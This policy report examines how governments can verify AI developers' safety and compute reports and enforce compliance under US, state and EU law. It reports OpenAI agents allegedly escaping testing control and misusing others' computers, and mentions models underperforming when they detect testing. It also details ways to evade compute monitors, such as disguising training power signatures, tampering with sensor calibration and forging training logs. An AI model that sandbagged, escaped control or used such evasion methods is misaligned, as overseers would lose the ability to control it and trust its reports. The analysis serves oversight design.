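In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a further set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul, and four more signed later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. The companies also promised not to develop or release the model in extreme cases.

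Eight of the 20 companies, or 40 per cent, had not published the promised document by November 2025, which is a poor result for a commitment that mostly requires writing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

The other 12 companies did publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave them low scores against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and who is responsible for doing so.

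The criteria are demanding and draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

These scores rate what companies have promised, so a company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it would outscore a careful company with a short one. The more worrying finding is that many of the promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. If a legislature required companies to report whether they were following their frameworks, a company with a vague one could truthfully report that it was.

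### Access for government testers

Developers have become more willing to let the American government test their models. In 2024 only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google and Microsoft would now presumably meet the criterion on sharing information with the government, raising the number of developers that meet it from two to four.

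However, an agreement does not show what a developer handed over. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. It also warns that companies in the 2026 scheme may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, which gives them a reason to share as little as they can.

Britain has had public disputes with AI developers over access and disclosure. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access for pre-release testing. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians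 accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "access". A developer might let testers use a finished model for three days through the same interface as its customers, or it might give them a version without safeguards for two months. Both count as access before release, so if an agreement does not specify the version of the model and the length of the test, a developer can keep its promise and still leave the testers dissatisfied.

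### India's two-week experiment

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It gave the platforms 15 days to report what they had done. The ministry had no clear statutory basis for this instruction and relied on general rules for internet companies, which did not mention permission for AI models.

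Start-ups and investors objected, and a minister said the advisory applied to large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that no longer required permission or a report. The episode doesn't show whether developers would have complied, because they had so little time to obey or refuse. It does suggest that a government with doubtful legal authority may back down before finding out whether developers will comply.

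### Incidents and public filings

Developers have a stronger reason to stay quiet when something has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Neither of the American executive orders requires a developer to tell a foreign government about an incident.

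Legislation has at least let outsiders check whether developers keep their published commitments. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied this, and they disagreed about what the framework meant. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published the framework and described how it had tested the model. Nobody outside the government could have checked an answer to BIS's survey in this way.

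SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and those reports are confidential. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission about models trained using more than 10^25 operations. Outsiders would find it hard to spot a missing notification. When Epoch AI searched for such models in 2025, it identified 33 and could not rule out another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold.

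### Did the letter to Anthropic put developers off?

After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, some people expected other developers to become less cooperative. An anonymous legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) asked why any developer would work with the government if inaccurate testing could lead to such drastic action. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group focused on new technology, predicted that companies would try to please regulators instead of customers. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension would affect industry compliance.

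Developers have not visibly withdrawn since then. OpenAI and Google cooperated with the government's informal reviews over the summer, and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the Accord in September.

This looks more like Chilson's prediction than the anonymous expert's. After what had happened to Anthropic, staying out of the voluntary scheme must have seemed riskier than joining it. But other things also happened over the summer, including OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, so the letter may not be the only cause.

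The letter may have had a worse effect on candour. Anthropic's trouble began when another company reported a jailbreak to the government. A developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model now has a good reason to fix it quietly, and a business partner that finds one may prefer to tell only the developer. Either could happen even if every company kept attending meetings and submitting models for testing. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but there wouldn't be any if the flaws went unreported.

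## Can a government check a report, or find one that was never filed?

If a developer opened its records, officials could check a compute report fairly well today. They would probably also notice if a leading American company trained a very large model and reported nothing. But most of the available tools for catching a company determined to deceive them are only designs or small experiments. Reports on what a model can do are harder to check than compute reports, because somebody has to run the model.

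In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing. To check declared computing, inspectors need to confirm that the developer trained the model as it described and that its test results are accurate. Ruling out undeclared computing requires knowing that every known data centre can account for its work and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

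### Chips, days and utilisation

Officials can estimate the compute used in a training run from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a chip with that peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could do that with 29,000 chips in 100 days.

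Such a run leaves records with several companies. The chip seller or cloud provider has invoices for the chips, and a cloud provider also knows how long its customer used them. The electricity supplier has meter readings. By Epoch AI's formula, 29,000 H100s with their servers and cooling would draw about 40 megawatts at peak. But usually only the developer's logs show utilisation.

The computing cluster reports that Biden's 2023 executive order called for would not have revealed this run. The order, published in the Federal Register, set the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, and this cluster's peak speed is 2.9 × 10^19. A developer willing to train for more than about a month could stay below that threshold and still exceed 10^26 operations. The developer would have had to report the model, but officials would have had no cluster report to compare it with.

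### How large a lie would the records expose?

Suppose the developer reports the 100-day run as 3 × 10^25 operations. That implies a utilisation of 12 per cent, which is low enough for officials to ask how the chips were used the rest of the time. If the developer replies that it was using them to serve customers, officials could ask for records of that work.

A smaller lie would be much harder to detect. If the developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations, the implied utilisation is an ordinary 36 per cent. The same chips running for the same 100 days could have performed between 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 per cent, so a government could not tell from invoices alone which side of the threshold the run was on.

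Officials also need to know the number format, or how many bits the chip uses for each number. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's older A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. An official who assumed the wrong format could be off by a factor of two.

A company can report a wrong figure without lying. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily track their exact compute use. They may also count different things. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Biden's order did not specify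 whether repeated operations counted.

Rough checks are still useful. Models just below and just above the threshold are much alike, so large lies matter most, and they are also the easiest to catch.

### Replaying part of the training

To settle a closer dispute, an inspector can repeat some of the training. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model made at intervals, along with the data used between them. The inspector reruns the training for a few of these intervals and compares the results. For a run of 10^26 operations, repeating 1 per cent would take about 29,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips for ten days.

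Researchers proposed this in 2021 under the name "proof-of-learning". *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later work found ways to forge logs that pass the check and take less computation than honest training. A developer subject to a reporting threshold would be tempted to forge a training history that was shorter than the real one but ended with the same model.

Exact replay used to be difficult because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. Gensyn's *OPEN-1B* (2026) solves this for one small model by fixing the order of the calculations, so anyone can repeat any step of its training on ordinary hardware and get an identical result. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays, which reduces the computation needed for checking. They tested this on training runs for language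 models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. A model near the 10^26 threshold would probably be hundreds of times larger.

Replay is also intrusive. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with companies that train models for clients, assumes that the auditor may inspect the model, its checkpoints and the relevant data. The auditor also needs the internal state of the training software, including that of its random number generator. This material includes some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer would want the replay to happen on its own premises or in a secure facility.

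And replay confirms only the training that the developer declared. The same chips might have trained something else as well.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

A government could look for unreported training runs by adding up the work that inspectors have verified and subtracting it from what the chips could have done. If too little capacity remains for a reportable training run, the developer cannot have hidden one on those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "compute accounting". Several groups are working on ways to do it without relying on the developer's word.

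**Power meters.** A meter on the electricity supply is hard for a developer to tamper with, but the energy used per operation varies widely. In measurements by Kimpson and colleagues on A100 chips, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. A developer can run its declared work on numbers that take little energy to process and use the saved energy for hidden work. The researchers hid computation equal to 41 per cent of a chip's capacity this way. They could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

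With much more access and some favourable assumptions, they reduced that limit to 5.9 per cent. One condition was knowing the chip's clock speed, but they found no way for inspectors to observe it today. If the 5.9 per cent figure held for a whole data centre, which nobody has shown, an operator with 200,000 chips could hide a run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days.

**Current sensors.** A more detailed recording can help show what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes recording 17 AI models with a probe clamped round a chip's power cables. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson used the same kind of probe to record permitted work, then looked for anything different. This method detected all 188 episodes of training that the researcher had hidden among ordinary use, typically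 within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That is a very good result, but it comes from one chip running a small model. The method also depends on initial calibration recordings that nobody has tampered with. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration recordings was enough to make the monitor miss training that ran alongside permitted work. No alarm revealed the tampering, and the monitor still detected undisguised training, so a simple check would not have exposed the problem.

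**Meters for whole buildings.** Training a large model alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes its power use rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise escaped detection for a whole day in up to 13 per cent of cases, but in small experiments it required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

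**Network taps.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would take a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind randomly chosen fingerprints and check that it matched the declared work. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The device would not stop secret training but would make it hard to get the resulting model out of the data centre. Its designers have published a specification but have not built it.

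*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof processor that would issue receipts for each chip's work. A developer could combine the receipts to prove that it had not trained any model above a threshold. Nvidia already sells chips that can prove to a customer which software they are running. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that technology still falls well short of resisting a hostile government with physical access to the chips.

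Much of this research is meant for treaties between countries that do not trust each other. An American agency checking an American company has an easier job, because it can question employees and compare documents from other companies that have no reason to lie for the developer. Next year, it would probably learn more from a cloud provider's bills and an interview with the engineer in charge than from any of these devices.

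### Finding a run that nobody reported

If no report was filed, officials have to start by tracing the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD and server makers such as Dell. Officials could then ask every large buyer what it did with its purchases.

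Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that an outside group, Epoch AI, has already linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 34 clusters like the one in the example.

New chips make the job harder. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. The example needs 29,000 chips, or just over three days of those shipments.

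Satellite images can help find the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is so large. This figure comes from a single analysis, in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed the smaller ones. The 40-megawatt cluster in the example would be visible. A developer could stay below 10 megawatts by using 5,000 chips, but the same run would take about 19 months, and by then its model might be well behind its competitors'.

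A satellite image shows only that a data centre exists, and the leading American developers already announce most of their large sites. Officials need to know whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. A cloud provider may not know either, and if a developer splits a training run across three providers, each will see only part of it.

Congress has been considering a narrower form of tracking in the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, to stop smugglers from taking them to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told a congressman they could do this, although their trade association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security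 Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill's option of "periodic" inspection might give smugglers time to prepare. The bill would do little to find an unreported training run in Texas, because it covers chips sent abroad and a chip's location does not reveal what it is being used for.

The people involved in a training run may be the best source of information about it. A 100-day run on 29,000 chips needs engineers, managers and suppliers, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple to set up, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

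### Estimates from outside the company

Once a developer releases a model, anyone can try to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, as well as by the methods described earlier (counting operations and comparing test scores).

The institute gives each estimate a confidence label, with a range that should contain the true figure nine times out of ten:

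| Label | Likely error, up or down | Range for an estimate of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Up to 10 times | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | Up to 31 times | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

Even a "confident" estimate must exceed 3 × 10^26 before its whole range is above the threshold. Such estimates cannot prove that a developer broke a rule, but they can give officials a reason to ask. If an outside estimate is 10^27 and the developer has filed nothing, officials are clearly justified in calling the developer.

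They also arrive late, and never for models that developers keep secret.

### What a compute count leaves out

Even an accurate figure can be misleading, partly because developers build several models from the same base. Suppose a company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses 2 × 10^25 more for each of three specialised versions. If the threshold is 10^26, the company owes no reports when the rule counts each stage of training separately, three when it counts the total for each finished version (1.1 × 10^26), and one when it counts all the training together (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese developer made R1 by training V3 further, but it notes that some policies might count every version separately.

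Synthetic data, training material written by another AI model, creates a similar problem. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If a larger model with a trillion active parameters generated 20 trillion of those tokens, that took another 4 × 10^25 operations, at two per parameter for each token. The total is 1.12 × 10^26 if the operations used to generate the data count, but Biden's order did not specify whether they did.

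Reinforcement learning is harder to count and harder to detect. The model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, so its power consumption may look like that of ordinary use of a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that the computers need to exchange updates less often than in other training. A developer can therefore spread the work over several sites, each with a cluster too small to require a report.

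Developers can also give a model more compute while people are using it, for example by letting it work longer on a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as capable as one above it. A model may stop improving long before it has used all the extra compute, but the essay predicts that developers will quickly raise that limit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses around 10^11 operations per request. Letting it use 10^14 would multiply that amount by a thousand without changing the training figure.

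*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that all of them depend on training compute and none creates a duty based on compute spent in use. A threshold that added the two together would be hard to apply, because customers decide how long a model works, so a developer could not know the total when it filed its report. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from extra compute in use. That seems more practical, although officials would have to decide which models qualify.

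The most serious weakness is that training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability by two thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A government could lower its threshold to match, but officials would have more trouble finding developers who ignored it, because a run of that size needs only about 3,200 chips for 100 days and draws about 4 megawatts, well below what satellites reliably detect.

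### Checking what a model can do

To check a report about a model's abilities, such as whether it can hack into a bank, officials have to run the model themselves or trust the developer's tests, because invoices don't show what a model can do.

Testers who run a model can still miss what it can do if they test it poorly. Getting the best performance out of a model, which researchers call elicitation, may take better instructions, software tools, extra training and many attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult cyberattack 2 per cent of the time. A tester who tries five times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, and so could honestly report that the model failed. An attacker who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

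A success proves that a model has an ability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Even 100 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of nearly 3 per cent. A developer that wanted a low score could stop testing early without falsifying anything. Officials should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were switched off. A model might also perform below its ability if it detected that it was being tested.

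Officials could check a developer's tests by repeating a random sample. If 1 per cent of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Models often give different answers to the same question, so a single mismatch would not prove fraud. Sampling also would not reveal tests the developer chose not to run, and skipping tests may be the easier way to cheat.

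The tested model may also differ from the one that customers get. If officials test a model on 1 March and the developer trains it further before releasing it on 20 March, the results may be out of date. A digital fingerprint of the weights would show that something had changed, and the receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could show that somebody had evaluated the model in use. But changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint, so officials would need a rule for which changes require a new test. The fingerprint would also miss changes outside the weights, and a developer can make the same model more dangerous by giving it better hacking tools or removing a filter.

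Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to check. They have no public test scores and no outside customers to report how they behave, and a scheme in which companies submit models shortly before release may never cover them. Compute reports have an advantage here because officials can use them to learn about a model before training starts. *Beyond Training* therefore treats compute thresholds as a useful first filter for models that might be highly capable. Officials would still have to test those models to find out whether they are.

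### Which checks need permission?

Officials can do some of this without asking anyone. For the rest they need consent or a legal power.

| Check | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates of training compute | Whether a released model is far above or below a threshold | Public data |
| Satellite images and estimates of chip shipments | Where large clusters probably are | Public or purchased data |
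| Tests of a released model | Some of what customers can make it do | An ordinary account, or a download if the weights are public |
| Sales, cloud and electricity records | Who had enough chips, and for how long | Consent from the company holding the records, or a legal demand |
| Training logs and replay | Whether a declared run happened as described | The developer's consent, or a legal demand |
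| Meters and network taps | Whether chips did undeclared work | Consent, or probably a new legal power |
| Tests of an unreleased model | What it can do before anyone outside can use it | Consent, or probably a new legal power |

The public checks are cheap enough to run on every developer, and officials could use them to decide whose records to request. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would help officials get those records while it remains in force, because it covers documents, sworn testimony and inspections. It does not clearly let them leave a monitoring device in a data centre for months, or run their own tests on a model that its developer has refused to share. Six developers have promised under the Accord to hire auditors, who might do both, but only as far as each company allows.

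## What happens when a developer does not comply, and what would a statute change?

A developer faces no fixed penalty for ignoring Executive Order 14409 or breaking its promises under the Accord. Lying is much riskier than saying nothing, because several general laws punish false statements to officials, customers or investors, but few of them punish silence. A statute can penalise silence too, as those in California, New York and the European Union do. However, the two American statutes carry small fines and do not require a developer to disclose that it is training a model.

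### One company keeps quiet and another lies

Suppose two American companies, each with annual revenue of $2 billion, train models using 3 × 10^26 operations each and sell them in California, New York and Europe. Each company has found in testing that its model can break into corporate networks without help. One company files nothing with any government. The other reports that it used 8 × 10^25 operations and tells officials that its tests found no serious hacking ability.

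If BIS had put its 2024 proposal into force under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a company that did not report would have broken the rule. A court could order it to answer, and wilful refusal is a crime with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. A company that knowingly and wilfully lied to BIS about something material could face a heavier penalty, because 18 U.S.C. 1001 makes such false statements to a federal agency a crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

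Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to take part, so the silent company has not violated it. The lying company has still committed a felony, because the statute on false statements also covers information provided voluntarily. The National Security Agency would probably discover the lie if it tested the model, but a developer that describes its model as weak at hacking may persuade officials not to ask for it.

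The Accord applies only to companies that have signed it. If both companies had signed and the silent one hired no auditor by 31 December, it would have broken its promise but would face no announced penalty. The other company might hire an auditor and then deceive that auditor. Federal rules forbid executives of listed companies to mislead the accountants who audit their financial statements, but no equivalent rule covers AI safety auditors.

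California does have a statute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers general-purpose models above 10^26 operations. It counts initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, which settles a question that BIS left open. A developer with revenue above $500 million must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
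- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents.

The silent company would owe up to $1 million for each violation, and it would face at least two penalties if it had published neither a framework nor a report. The lying company would owe the same if it used its false figure as an excuse to publish nothing. It might owe a further penalty for what it said about hacking, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but that would not help a company that had seen its own test results.

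Neither company would violate SB 53 by failing to report the training run itself. The law does not require developers to notify the state before or during training, or to report how many operations a model took. The 10^26 threshold only determines which developers must meet the law's other publishing and reporting requirements.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of these duties. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they register by filing a statement of their names, offices, main owners and contacts. A company that failed to file would face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, and the state's Attorney General could separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

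New York will also publish a list of the developers that have registered. This is an easy way to catch a company that hasn't registered, because competitors, journalists and employees can see that its name is missing.

The main penalties in both state laws apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and hardly any sales could train the same model as these developers. It would still have to publish a shorter report and disclose incidents, but could not be fined under those provisions if it did neither. New York originally defined a large developer by compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so that definition would presumably have covered this start-up.

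### The European version

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what Biden wanted, and its penalties are much larger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. In this example, the threshold is a thirtieth of the total training operations, so the notice could be due before training was well under way.

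Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million, or up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

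For either imagined company, 3 per cent of turnover is $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum for a single violation. The silent company could owe that for failing to notify, and the lying company could owe it for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. The Commission does not have to prove intent, because the AI Act also allows fines for negligence. A developer that carelessly miscounted its operations might therefore escape prosecution under the DPA but still be fined in Europe.

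The AI Act does not apply to a developer that keeps its models out of Europe, but few large developers would want to give up that market.

| Scheme | Duty | Threshold | Who may inspect | Penalty | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA rule, as BIS proposed it | Notify BIS of training runs and clusters, then answer questions | 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | Federal officials, with consent or a warrant for premises | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful refusal | BIS, the President or Congress; the Act also expires |
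| Executive Order 14409 | None; developers may offer access | A classified cyber test | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None | The President |
| The Accord | Promises on controls, auditors and board oversight | None; six named companies | Auditors that the companies hire | None announced | The White House and the companies |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents and internal risks | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nobody named in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | California's legislature; Congress could override it |
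| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration | The same | Nobody named in the Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | New York's legislature; Congress could override it |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The Commission and experts it appoints | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can change the number; EU legislators can change the rest |

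Officials in California and New York can read what developers send, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give them a right to test a model or enter a data centre, as the inspection column shows. They would have to rely on the general subpoena power of their state's Attorney General.

### General laws that punish falsehood

Without a reporting statute, the government can still use laws not written for AI, most of which govern what companies say.

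The statute on false statements also makes it a crime to conceal a material fact from a federal agency by a "trick, scheme, or device". Courts have held that concealment is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to disclose, so prosecutors could not use this provision against the silent company unless the law required it to report. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the concealment convictions of an official who had left facts out of a request for ethics advice, because no law required him to include them. A binding federal reporting duty would therefore expose a developer that schemed to hide a training run to a possible five-year sentence, in addition to the fine for not reporting.

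Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue a company whose public statements mislead its customers, so a developer that advertises "rigorous outside audits" and has none risks a lawsuit. Although the Accord has no penalties of its own, it could matter here because six companies made their promises in public. But prosecutors would have to show that a promise was specific enough to mislead someone, and a promise to take safety seriously is probably too vague.

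Securities law works in a similar way for companies that sell shares. A federal rule bans false statements and half-truths that would matter to investors. Suppose Meta or Google's parent, Alphabet, told shareholders that it tested every model for hacking ability before staff used it, when it had stopped doing so six months earlier. Shareholders who lost money when the truth came out could sue. They would have no case under that rule if the company had never mentioned testing, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the rule.

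If a government contract requires reports, the agency can end the contract when the supplier stops reporting, and a supplier that lies to get paid may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

Together, these laws give developers a reason to say as little as possible about safety, since they can be sued for each detailed promise they publish and break, and face much less legal risk if they promise nothing. Customers and investors want some reassurance, so developers will still publish something, but their lawyers will tend to prefer vague wording.

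### California's suit against OpenAI

The best current example is the lawsuit California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards for these experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

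Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

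The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Bonta wants court orders to change how OpenAI operates, repayment of any money it obtained improperly, and the profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

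The size of that penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, they would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted misleading messages to the public instead, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of a medical device, based on a count of individual communications.

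The nuisance claim is about dangerous conduct and would stand even if OpenAI had said nothing about safety, while the deception claim depends on the company's public statements. Neither claim makes it an offence merely to keep an incident private. Bonta can use the gap between 80 incidents and 27 as evidence that the statements were misleading, but the deception claim would be much weaker if OpenAI had published nothing reassuring.

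### Can a subpoena make a company talk?

A subpoena is the main tool states have against a developer that stays silent. Bonta served one on OpenAI on 30 September. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced another in August. Fifteen states also jointly demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

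Bonta complains that OpenAI has so far answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and in the meantime the company decides how much to hand over.

Officials also have to know there is something to ask about. They learned of the July attack because it had a victim, and KQED notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Officials might never learn of a training run that harms nobody, so the silent company in the example might never receive a subpoena.

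Florida's lawsuit goes further in some respects. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, on ten counts that include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Strict liability does not require proof that the company was careless or lied. Like nuisance, though, it is a remedy for dangerous products and harm, and officials would not learn about a model through it before something went wrong.

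### What the statutes add

Under SB 53, a developer can look up the penalty for a violation in advance, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled or injured. But the penalty is small compared with the cost of training. At $2 an hour for each chip, the hypothetical training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $420 million, so a $1 million penalty would add about a quarter of one per cent.

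California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million late in the process, and New York's cut theirs from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company with a reputation to protect may care more about the finding against it than about the fine, but concern for its reputation is less likely to restrain a company that hides its training runs.

**Whistleblower protection.** SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for warning state or federal authorities about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act, and from using contracts to prevent such warnings. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the warning. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates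 to anyone who uses it.

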